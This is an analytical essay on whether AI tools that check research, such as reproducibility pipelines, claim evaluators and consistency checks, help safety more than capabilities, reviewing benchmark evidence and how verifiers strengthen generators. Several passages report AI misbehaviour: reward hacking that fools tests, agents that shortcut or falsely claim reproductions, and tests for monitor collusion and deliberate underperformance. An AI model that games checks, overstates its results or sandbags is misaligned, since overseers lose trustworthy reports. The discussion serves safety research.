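# Tools that check AI work versus tools that produce it: does building checkers limit capability spillover?

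## What is the proposal, and what does it assume?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody meant them to have. The part that deals with goals is called alignment. Much of this research now uses language models to write experiment code, summarise papers, grade answers and, in some projects, choose what to try next. The people who build these tools worry that anything that speeds up safety research may speed up the development of more powerful AI as much or more.

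One proposal for limiting capability spillover is to build tools that check research but not tools that produce it. A program that invents and runs experiments obviously helps people make stronger models, but a program that reruns a published experiment and reports whether the numbers match does not obviously do so.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover, or a capability externality, is the speed-up in general AI capabilities that results from work meant for safety. A coding assistant built for safety researchers could cause it. Suppose its builders find that these researchers spend most of their day on ordinary engineering, such as loading models, writing training loops, launching runs and finding out why some of them crashed, and they design the assistant to do this well. It will be equally useful to a team that wants a model with higher scores, because that team does the same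 engineering. If the builders publish the assistant, safety and capabilities work will benefit in proportion to the number of engineers in each. If twenty engineers work on capabilities for every one who works on safety (an invented figure), one of every 21 hours the assistant saves will be an hour of safety work.

Coordinal Research, a start-up founded to speed up alignment research, described a scaffold in its funding pitch. A scaffold is software that gives a language model tools and a sequence of steps. This one takes any research plan, does the background reading, writes the software, evaluates the results and drafts a report, so it could also carry out a plan for making a model more capable.

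An equal speed-up for both kinds of work still does damage. A commenter under Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), an essay on plausible but wrong AI output, explained why. If the capabilities that help safety are also the dangerous ones, a project that brings them a day closer gains nothing for safety. Researchers who only want better assistants could get them by waiting six months. Some protective work needs calendar time and gets little from faster tools, so it falls behind when everything else speeds up. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples campaigning for a pause in AI development, raising money for a promising alignment technique, and developing technology to verify how people use computing power.

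Nobody can say with much precision how large the spillover from a given research tool is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, notes that a system that accelerates defensive science can also accelerate the offensive variant, and that no public benchmark yet measures the balance between the two for agents that run the whole research loop.

### Differential development

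Builders who accept that their tools will have side effects can still ask which to build first. Differential development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. The order of arrival matters because, for example, a method for detecting deceptive models is worth far more a month before such models appear than a month after.

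Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) apply this idea to AI tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They are concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They recommend speeding up three groups of applications: tools that help people anticipate events and judge what is true, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers; tools that help groups agree, such as automated negotiators and treaty verification; and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as automated safety research, information security and screening for pandemic pathogens. They would like perhaps 30% of the people in the existential risk field to focus on this now, and they think more than half could sensibly do so by the time the applications matter most.

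They claim that deliberate effort can achieve only a modest amount. Markets will supply most valuable applications soon after the technology allows, so a push might gain a few weeks for an obviously profitable tool and many months for a neglected one. But when AI is moving fast, capabilities change considerably in a few months, and a small push could put a safeguard in place before the danger it addresses. They propose curating training data, defining good ways to grade performance, building scaffolding, persuading whoever controls the computing power to devote some of it to these applications, and fixing poor interfaces. A small group can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a harmful application usually takes a consensus.

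Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argue that spillover depends on how close an application is to AI development. An automated negotiator, which is far from it, might shorten the time to powerful AI by adding to hype and investment, or lengthen it by drawing talented people off other AI work, but either effect is probably very small. Automated research is much closer, because automating one field of research may help to automate the next. For applications like this, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress as a whole came later. There is no general rule for trading one off against the other. The result depends on whether someone thinks faster AI progress is a disaster or a mild inconvenience, and Forethought does not try to settle which view is right.

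Joe Carlsmith, who calls the wider strategy "AI for AI safety", reaches a similar conclusion from a very simple model in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025). He defines the capability frontier as the most powerful system a developer has built, and the safety range as the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The frontier needs to stay below the safety range at every step on the way to superintelligence. AI labour can raise both. In the capability feedback loop, better AI helps to build still better AI. In the safety feedback loop, better AI improves alignment research, risk evaluation, coordination and governance. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it, and it seems likely to do neither if safety work relies on slow human labour while capability work uses fast automated labour.

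Carlsmith therefore recommends automating alignment research, starting with work that experiments or formal methods can check. The first milestone is AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts. Carlsmith's longer essay on the subject, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that automated empirical researchers could then test and improve the methods for evaluating work that can't be checked this way.

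The proposal to favour checkers takes its general aim from Forethought and Carlsmith and adds a rule that neither of them gives, which is to make checkers and avoid producers. Forethought's list includes both kinds of tool. Carlsmith wants automated researchers, which are producers, and treats evaluation as the main obstacle to getting good ones.

### Tools that check and tools that produce

A generation-side tool produces new work, such as ideas, code, experiments, proofs or papers. Coordinal's scaffold is one example. Another is the system in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, in which the company's model Claude tried to correct ten alignment failures in other models and found fixes for all ten. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds technical research, has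 invited proposals for a third example, open-source agents that read papers, generate hypotheses and design or run experiments.

A verification-side tool evaluates existing work, for example by checking whether a result reproduces or whether the evidence supports a claim. One kind is the reproducibility pipeline, an automated process that reruns or rebuilds a study and compares the results with those reported. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a national pipeline for computational science, with a three-year pilot costing $10 million. When an author submits a paper, one AI agent would extract the results to be tested, a second would run the author's code to see whether it yields them, a third would look for coding errors and odd data, and a fourth would test whether the main findings survive reasonable changes to the analysis. Each component of the analysis would then get a green,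 amber or red badge.

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to logically linked questions fit together. For example, a forecasting model might say that a bill has a 70% chance of passing this year and, when asked separately, that it has a 40% chance of failing. These add up to more than 100%, so we can tell that at least one is wrong before we know what happens to the bill. The remaining example is the claim evaluator, a model that reads a paper and grades whether its evidence supports its conclusions. It often uses a rubric, a list of specific requirements that it marks one by one, such as "reports results on held-out data" or "compares with the strongest earlier method".

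Under these definitions, a tool's category depends on its output. A checker may still produce a good deal of work along the way. IFP's agents, for example, would have to rebuild software environments and run whole analyses before awarding a badge. A system that writes new safety tests is generation-side because a test is new work, even though someone will later use it to judge a model.

In machine learning, a verifier, or checker, is any procedure or model that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. The generator is the model or system that produces the candidates. The simplest way to combine them, best-of-n selection, leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n candidates, and the user keeps the one that the verifier rates highest.

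Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The model attempts a problem many times, say 64, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeated over many thousands of problems, this can make a model much better at the task. The score, called the reward signal, is a proxy for what the developers want. Where the two differ, a model can learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model rewarded for the number of software tests passed may learn to write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

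How much users can rely on a verifier depends heavily on its false positive rate, the share of bad candidates it accepts. If only 10 of 100 research claims are sound, a verifier that accepts every sound claim and 10% of the unsound ones will accept 19 claims, 9 of them wrong. Nearly half the accepted claims are wrong, even with a false positive rate that looks low, because most of the original claims were unsound.

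### Tools that improve when the model does

Many of these tools are built around a language model that the builder can replace with a stronger one. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research but writing in a personal capacity, wants safety pipelines into which any new model can be "plugged in" for an immediate gain, much as AI code editors improve on the day a new model comes out. One example is trusted monitors, which are models that developers have enough reason to trust with watching other models. Before a release, researchers prepare tests for whether a model would collude with the systems it watches, whether it deliberately underperforms when it knows it is being tested, and whether it is badly misaligned. They run the tests on release day and, if the new model passes, start using it as a monitor. The aim is for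 model N to improve the safety of model N+1 from the first day. Coordinal similarly designed its system so that present limitations would disappear as the underlying models improved.

This makes the choice between building a checker and building a producer more important. A builder who releases a research agent today may judge the spillover to be slight, based on what the agent can do with today's models. The next model makes the agent a better researcher for everyone who has a copy, with no further work from the builder. A checker's verdicts improve in the same way. If verdicts really are harmless to share, the builder can let that improvement continue. If they are not, the harm also grows with each new model, and the builder cannot recall a tool that anyone can download.

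### The argument and its premises

The case for building checkers starts from the claim that, across research as a whole, AI systems produce work faster than anyone can establish whether it is any good. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds them better at producing than at verifying at every stage it examines. Reliable judgement is therefore scarce. It is scarcest in safety, where many questions have no clean test and a mistake may be impossible to undo, so a good checker provides what safety research most lacks. A capabilities team needs one less because it can usually see whether a score went up. A checker also outputs only verdicts, so obtaining one doesn't give anyone a better producer. On this argument, a builder who wants to help safety while keeping the spillover small should build checkers.

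This takes three things for granted.

1. Builders can make checking tools good enough to rely on. If they cannot, flawed work goes through with a stamp of approval on it, and researchers may be worse off than they were with no tool.
2. A tool that only checks does not make AI better at producing. If it does, whoever builds a checker has also built a component of a stronger producer, and the spillover returns.
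3. Safety research is shorter of checking than capabilities research is. If it is not, even a flawless checker speeds up both about equally, and the relative gain is gone.

Premise 1 rests on the hope that checking tends to be easier than producing. For example, it takes some work to find by hand two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 and 97 do. Demski makes the same point about mathematical proofs, but complains that the models of early 2025 tended to produce convincing proofs rather than correct ones. Research claims are rarely as easy to check as a multiplication, so this hope needs evidence from actual tools.

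Premise 2 is intuitively plausible, since a red badge on a paper lets readers know that a result is broken without fixing it. However, a verdict can also serve as a reward signal. Carlsmith says evaluation matters so much for automating anything partly because people can train directly on an evaluation signal.

Most of the published reasoning concerns premise 3. Carlsmith sorts research by how one can evaluate it. "Number go up" research is the easiest to evaluate because one looks at a score, and it is common in capabilities work. Ordinary science, which one evaluates through experiments and predictions, is harder, and it includes much alignment research. Conceptual research is the hardest because, for now, no experiment or proof can settle the question and people can only think about whether an argument is good. Alignment needs some of that too, for instance to judge whether the overall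 case for deploying a new system holds up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They think alignment research is full of these tasks, and that automated researchers could therefore produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even with no intent to deceive.

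A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* went further, arguing that capabilities work can ultimately be tested against hard measures such as revenue from AI, whereas alignment work can be tested only against fallible human judgement. The reader added that a capabilities project that goes wrong can try again, a difference in stakes that Carlsmith had also pointed out. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, complain that developers routinely withhold what outsiders need to evaluate safety claims, so the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. None of this shows that capabilities researchers have good ways to check their own work, and *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* suggests that the two fields share many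 of their bottlenecks.

It helps to see which route of spillover each premise is supposed to close. Let s be the proportional speed-up that a checker gives to safety research, c the speed-up it gives to capabilities researchers who simply use it, and r the further speed-up that comes from training new models on its verdicts. For safety to gain ground the builder needs

s > c + r.

Premise 1 is that s is well above zero, premise 2 is that r is close to zero, and premise 3 is that s is larger than c. A capabilities team might run a reproduction tool on its own experiments and catch a bug that would have delayed it by a month, without ever training anything on the tool's verdicts. That benefit counts toward c, so premise 2 does not apply to it.

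The inequality can also hold when premise 2 is not perfectly true, because if direct use helps safety much more than capabilities, there is room for some r. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt allow for this when they discuss metrics, which they want people to build because metrics speed up the development of the systems scored on them. The ideal metric improves few other skills, but safety can still gain relative to capabilities if there is some spillover. But anyone who thinks that safety mostly needs more calendar time will count c and r as harms in themselves, however large s is.

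### Who has made the argument

Explicit statements of this argument are rare. Essays, funding calls and project pitches contain parts of it, but they usually leave out the step from building protective tools first to building checkers instead of producers.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization, made the closest proposal from a funder in a call for proposals that had closed by February 2026. It acknowledged a possible downside but judged that the tools' net effect was more likely to be positive, since they seemed suited to improving models' transparency, calibration and alignment with truth. It also scoped the call to avoid rewarding capabilities with "agentic or deceptive potential", and favoured tools that increase understanding and support good decisions. This resembles the case for checkers, but the call does not separate tools that check from tools that produce. A tool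 that helps a model express knowledge more accurately fits the call, even though it also produces better text.

Other funders and builders don't make this distinction, or make a different one. The Foresight Institute invites proposals for formal verification tools, which prove that software meets its specification, in the same call as its open-source research agents. IFP argues that automated reproduction would reduce waste in science, citing $28 billion a year of misdirected biomedical research. It also gives faster scientific progress, including in computer science, as a reason to build the system, and does not discuss capability spillover. Coordinal Research responded to what it called capabilities concerns by restricting access, keeping the core infrastructure private, admitting only vetted alignment researchers and publishing only the resulting research.

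The more common view among safety researchers is that AI should become better at safety work in particular, whatever kind of tool is used. Demski argued in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that making language models more useful for safety research than for capabilities research should be a safety priority, and suggested pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, want AI to be able to fully automate safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones, and accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes such plans and reports having seen no clear write-up of the objections to them.

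## What do research-checking tools do, and how well do they work?

A checker can make a mistake by accepting bad work, which the false positive rate measures, or by rejecting sound work, which is a false alarm. Premise 1, that builders can make checkers good enough to rely on, holds only if both mistakes are uncommon. Most published tests measure only one of them well.

### Reproducibility pipelines

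Most pipelines follow the same basic steps. An AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) reads the paper and lists the claims it can test. It downloads whatever code, data and trained models the authors released and rebuilds the software environment, which often requires finding old versions of libraries. If the authors released no code, the agent writes its own. It then runs the experiment and compares its result with the published one. The comparison has to allow for some difference, because retraining a model from a different random starting point rarely gives exactly the same number.

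Agents can cut corners at this last step. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, warn that an agent told only to replicate a paper may stop halfway, or count a figure copied from the paper's own files as a success. Their workflow makes the agent record, for every claim, the run that produced the output, the code and settings, and the comparison with the published result. Separate checks then look for gaps in the records and for copied files before a claim counts as matched. In twelve runs on four papers, without access to the papers' original code, all 158 claims passed. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent chose the claims and wrote the rule for accepting each one, and both varied between runs on the same paper.

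A Princeton team built CORE-Bench in 2024 from published papers in computer science, medicine and social science, with questions that people set in advance. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code and data with only a readme file as a guide, and it must run the code and answer questions about the results. The best agent scored around 20% at first. In December 2025 the team declared the benchmark solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini had run Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and scored 78%. The same model had scored 42% in the team's own scaffold. According to the leaderboard on Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the 78% run cost $87 for the whole test, or about $2 a paper.

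The team then checked the failures by hand. Eight of the rejected answers were right, and a ninth task was impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. With these corrections, the score rose to 95%. The team had run each experiment three times and accepted any answer within the range that those runs predicted. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader wrongly rejected some answers that differed only by rounding.

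In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the agents' logs and found more problems, with errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut was an answer already in one of the released files, which an agent could read without running anything. After they repaired or removed these tasks and added new ones, the best agent still scored 100% on the 39 tasks in the new version. Two agents also scored 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. But across repeated runs, the agents passed 93% of the time and reported an average confidence of only 32%, and no agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A user therefore cannot rely on that confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck.

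These agents do save people time. In the same study, five evaluators tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent. Sessions without the agent took about twice as long, and five of those 25 sessions hit a three-hour limit. The agent did all the work itself in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. Nadgir and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers for these papers, so the experiment measured speed but not accuracy.

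A larger gap in this evidence is that CORE-Bench contains only papers its builders had already managed to rerun. It therefore measures how often an agent fails on a good paper, but not how often it passes a bad one. The shortcuts suggest one way an agent could pass a bad paper. If it reads a number from the paper's own output file, it will confirm that number whether or not the code produces it.

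In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a harder and more realistic sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, including papers with no released code. For each paper, they picked the least computationally demanding experiment that supports the central claim. Before any agent started, they set the number to match, the tolerance and a limit on computing time. For example, one paper reports 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, and the agent had to reach that figure in an experiment it ran itself.

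| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run it | 27% |
| No code | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

The table shows how much a pipeline depends on what authors release. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the results do not show what the strongest models can do.

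The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. Over 400 attempts they claimed 128 reproductions, while a separate grader, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed 73 from the logs and output files. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader confirmed 10, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, 19 to the grader's 27. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the grader's marks, and their verdicts matched the grader's with an F1 of 0.82. F1 accounts for both missed successes and wrongly credited ones, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

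When a reproduction fails, the tool is often to blame. In RECLAIM, failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing budget, so most agents stopped well before running out. In 63 runs, the agent rewrote the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Some software would not install because the test machines had an unusual type of processor. In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully and still missed the target. These misses could be due to the agent, the random seed, the hardware or an error in the paper. Nobody can tell which, because no human has reproduced the papers on the same machines. The release was at fault for seven papers, where a released file gave a different setting from the one in the paper.

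When a tool often fails to reproduce sound papers, its failure verdicts are unreliable. In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 80 are sound, and a tool reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the others. It will fail 67 papers, 47 of them sound, so a failure will be wrong 70% of the time and is hardly evidence against a paper. A tool that reproduces 95% of the sound papers and none of the others will fail 24, only 4 of them sound, so its failures are worth investigating.

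The same doubt applies to a widely reported run by SAI Labs, which the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan co-founded. In July 2026 SAI published a check of all 168 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for talks, fewer than 1% of its submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that SAI's agents completed 105 reproductions. They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* also reports 34 and eight papers, but out of 92 with at least five testable claims. It gives the lower threshold as more than two claims, which is the same as more than 40% for a paper with exactly five. On either count, about a third of the papers passed the lower threshold and fewer than a tenth passed the higher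 one.

This does not mean that nine in ten of the field's best papers are wrong, because a good part of the shortfall came from the tool's limits. The agents reproduced a median of 28% to 30% of a paper's claims, but the median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. SAI's most convincing findings are specific discrepancies that a reader can confirm without rerunning anything. One paper described a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the model its authors released had 6.31% of them trained. Another included a table of scores from a judge model that does not appear in the released code.

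Full reproduction is also expensive. SAI put the median cost of fully rerunning one of these papers at about $8,900. Seventeen of the papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and one would cost nearly $2.2 million. A RECLAIM run cost about $12, largely because it covered one small experiment.

A larger effort produced direct evidence that verdicts depend on who runs the agent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the research site AlphaXiv organised a challenge to reproduce every ICML 2026 paper. Under the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, agents had to list the major claims, log each attempt and validate the logbook before publishing it. Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers and verified at least one claim in about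 half. For 242 papers, though, independent teams reached conflicting results, so at least one team's verdict on a claim was mistaken or rested on a different test.

### Evaluators of research claims

A claim evaluator looks for the evidence behind each of a paper's claims without rerunning anything. This takes far fewer resources than a reproduction and can still catch practical problems. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the problems agents reported in machine-learning papers and their code with those human users had posted. Without running the code, the agents reported a problem related to one posted by users for about 90% of papers, but they were poor at locating it precisely.

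These tools have improved fast. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, introduced a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. No model at the time found more than about 21% of them. In October 2026, a team under Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California reported a far better result in *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint on medRxiv. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, the test extends a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials with planted flaws, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments at random. The reviewers found 27% of the flaws. Of the 15 language models Rust's team tried, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the worst found more than half.

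The comparison with people makes the models look better than they are. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, so many may have stopped after finding one that justified rejection, whereas a model keeps checking. The models can also apply guidelines for clinical trials that were not yet in common use in 2008. Memorisation of the papers is a less likely explanation for the models' results, because the detection rate reached 99% on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended.

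The jump from 21% to 96% comes partly from newer models and partly from an easier task. A planted violation of a well-known rule is probably easier to spot than a real mistake that the authors and the journal's reviewers missed, and clinical trials follow stricter rules than most research does.

False alarms were common. The models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where a paper had no planted flaws. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because some of these criticisms could be right and nobody has a verified list of the flaws already in the papers. The most common criticism was that a paper's conclusions went further than its results, and the models made it about unaltered papers from leading medical journals. If one paper in ten had a serious flaw and a model raised a false alarm on 14% of the rest, more than half of the papers it flagged would be sound.

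For AI research, the main evidence is *To Err Is Human* (2025), a Stanford-led study that used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The checker looked for objective mistakes in formulas, derivations, calculations, figures and tables, not matters of opinion such as novelty. It reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. The average rose less at two other venues, from 4.1 to 5.2 at the ICLR conference between 2018 and 2025, and from 5.0 to 5.5 at the journal TMLR in about three years. Human experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. At that rate, roughly one of the 5.9 is a false alarm. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, and the review could not measure how many mistakes the checker had missed.

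Finding a mistake in an equation is easier than judging whether a paper is any good. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard generated AI reviews and compared them with 134 well-paid human reviews. A second AI model chose the AI review every time, and former journal editors preferred it in 87% of the pairs they saw. Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that the study overclaims and does not support its headline. Preference is a weak test, because a reader can prefer a thorough, well-written review without knowing whether its criticisms are correct. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* also reports that authors can trick AI reviewers into giving a paper a higher score.

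AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a recent experiment in which AI agents wrote two papers on questions from real, unpublished studies. The agents ran their drafts through AI review tools, and the original researchers then reviewed the finished papers. The tools raised many of the objections that the researchers later made, but drew more lenient conclusions from them. On one paper, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agent's self-review mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the researchers rejected outright, and one tool recommended accepting early drafts. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that AI reviewers are better at finding faults than at judging how serious they are.

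### An audit that needs an audit

A checker's findings can reach the public before anyone has checked them, as happened in a recent economics dispute. In autumn 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of wealth concentration feature in arguments for a wealth tax. The anonymous auditor reported 147 serious problems, 53 of them "major defects" and 94 "major contested choices". According to the audit, none overturned a paper's core result, but the size of the headline effects often did not hold up. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it had appeared six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires.

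The auditor released the findings but not the underlying code or data. Pielke, a researcher who had recently used Claude Code to replicate a 1999 study of hurricane damage, objected that replications must themselves be replicable, because AI tools will find real errors but also make false claims of error. Some discrepancies come from revised data or definitions rather than mistakes. When Pielke updated the hurricane study with current temperature records and definitions, the number of El Niño years in the original period fell from 22 to 20.

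Without the code, checking whether Saez and Zucman made 53 major errors means working through those allegations one at a time. The other 94 are disagreements about method, on which competent economists may take either side. The audit was probably quick to produce, but settling it will take a lot of the expert labour that checking tools are meant to save. A tool's verdict saves that labour only if it comes with evidence that is much easier to check than the original work.

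### Consistency checks

A consistency check avoids this problem because anyone can verify the result with simple arithmetic. The tool starts from one question and generates logically related ones, such as a question about the opposite event or a rewording of the original. It gives the model each question separately, so that the model has no access to its earlier answers.

The size of an inconsistency also limits how accurate the answers can be. If a forecasting model gives 0.70 to an event and 0.45 to the event not happening, the excess is

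0.70 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.15.

Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the two forecasts must be off by 0.075 or more. A trader could also profit from the error. If the forecaster will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 45 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, the trader can sell both for $1.15, pay out $1 either way and keep 15 cents.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to find mistakes in models whose answers people cannot verify, because the model is better than any person or no right answer is available. They found inconsistencies in all three areas they tried. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records moved back and forth over the years, although such records can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant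 bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues turned the betting argument into a general score, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts. They automated the process from writing questions to scoring answers. Once the events had resolved, they found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. This makes the check useful for comparing forecasters long before the outcomes are known.

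Forecasts can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.90 and its negation 0.10 passes, even if the event's real probability is 0.20. Any set of forecasts that obeys the laws of probability will pass, and infinitely many such sets are badly wrong about the world. A model that bases all its answers on one false belief may be very consistent, because the same error affects every answer.

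A clear inconsistency therefore proves that something is wrong, but passing a consistency check proves little. A reproducibility pipeline is more informative when it succeeds. If an honest rerun matches the published number, that is good evidence that the code produces it, whereas a failed rerun may have many innocent causes. Neither tool can determine whether an experiment measured the right thing.

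### How much of this concerns AI safety?

Very little of this evidence concerns AI safety papers. CORE-Bench covers computer science, medicine and social science, and Rust's team used clinical trials. RECLAIM, SAI and Hugging Face drew on general machine-learning conferences. Those conferences publish some safety research, so agents have very likely tried to reproduce some safety results, but the success rates above combine all topics. A direct test would give agents safety findings that people had already tried to replicate, some successfully and some not, and compare the agents' verdicts with the human ones.

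Without one, the best guide is how closely a piece of safety research resembles the papers in the existing tests. Pipelines should work well on an experiment that trains a small open model to misbehave and measures whether a fix works, if the researchers release their code. Studies of commercial models are harder to check. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that depend on paid access to a closed model, and safety researchers often study such models. SAI found four papers that nobody can now reproduce because they relied on models that are no longer available. An outside pipeline also can't rerun an experiment on a system that its developer has never released.

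Claim evaluators can at least read such a report. But they score best in a field with detailed written standards for a sound study, and safety research has no equally settled standards for, say, showing that a model is not hiding its abilities. The fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe are even less like anything in these tests. Consistency checks need neither code nor an answer key, so a developer could ask a model separately how likely a system is to be safe and how likely it is to be unsafe, then check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. That would expose careless answers, but Bowkis and colleagues fear a convincing and badly mistaken safety assessment, which could pass every such check.

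## How can a tool that only checks make a producer stronger?

A tool that only checks can make AI better at producing, so Premise 2 of the case for checkers, that it does not, is false as a general claim. A user can run a generator many times and use a checker to pick the answer. A developer can train the generator on the answers that pass, or use the checker's verdicts as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Training a model to check may also make that model better at producing. The size of these gains depends on the checker, above all on how much bad work it accepts.

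### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose a generator gets a certain kind of problem right 2% of the time. If someone asks it the same problem 100 times, the chance that every answer is wrong is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, at least one answer is right, and a perfect verifier will find it. Together, the generator and verifier solve about 87% of these problems, even though the generator hasn't changed.

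Real verifiers make mistakes. Take one that accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and it accepts 18 of them, but it also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

If the builder cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, the verifier accepts about one wrong answer alongside the 18 right ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 95%. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of ending up with a right answer approaches this share as the number of attempts grows, but never exceeds it. The table shows the formula's results for this example, assuming the user submits one of the accepted answers at random.

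| Verifier | Accepted answers that are right | Problems solved with 100 attempts | Problems solved with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positives | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 1% false positives | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| 0.1% false positives | 95% | 81% | 95% |
| Perfect | 100% | 87% | almost 100% |

If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, making ten times as many attempts doesn't improve the user's chance of ending up with a correct one. Cutting that error rate to 0.1% raises the chance from 27% to 81% with 100 attempts. To get the same result with the original verifier, a developer would need a generator that is right about 19% of the time instead of 2%.

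This puts premises 1 and 2 in tension. A builder who wants people to rely on a checker will work hard to lower its false positive rate, and that same improvement adds the most value for anyone with a weak generator and plenty of computing power.

The gains are usually smaller in practice because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. In Iyengar's example, a small Llama model solves an average problem from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Verifiers also tend to fail together. A third of the wrong answers on one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. When the same wrong answers fool most judges, a majority vote can lower the share of accepted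 answers that are right.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested selection with 37 open models, each of which could serve as solver or verifier. It defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's own accuracy. In the example above, the gain is 25 points with 5% false positives and 93 points with 0.1%. Across 144 pairings, verifier gain predicted well how much a solver improved when it had up to ten tries to produce an answer the verifier accepted. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. So a laboratory cannot fully replace an outside checker by having its own model recheck answers, and a good published checker may well give it something new. The models tested were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),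 and the pattern may differ in larger ones.

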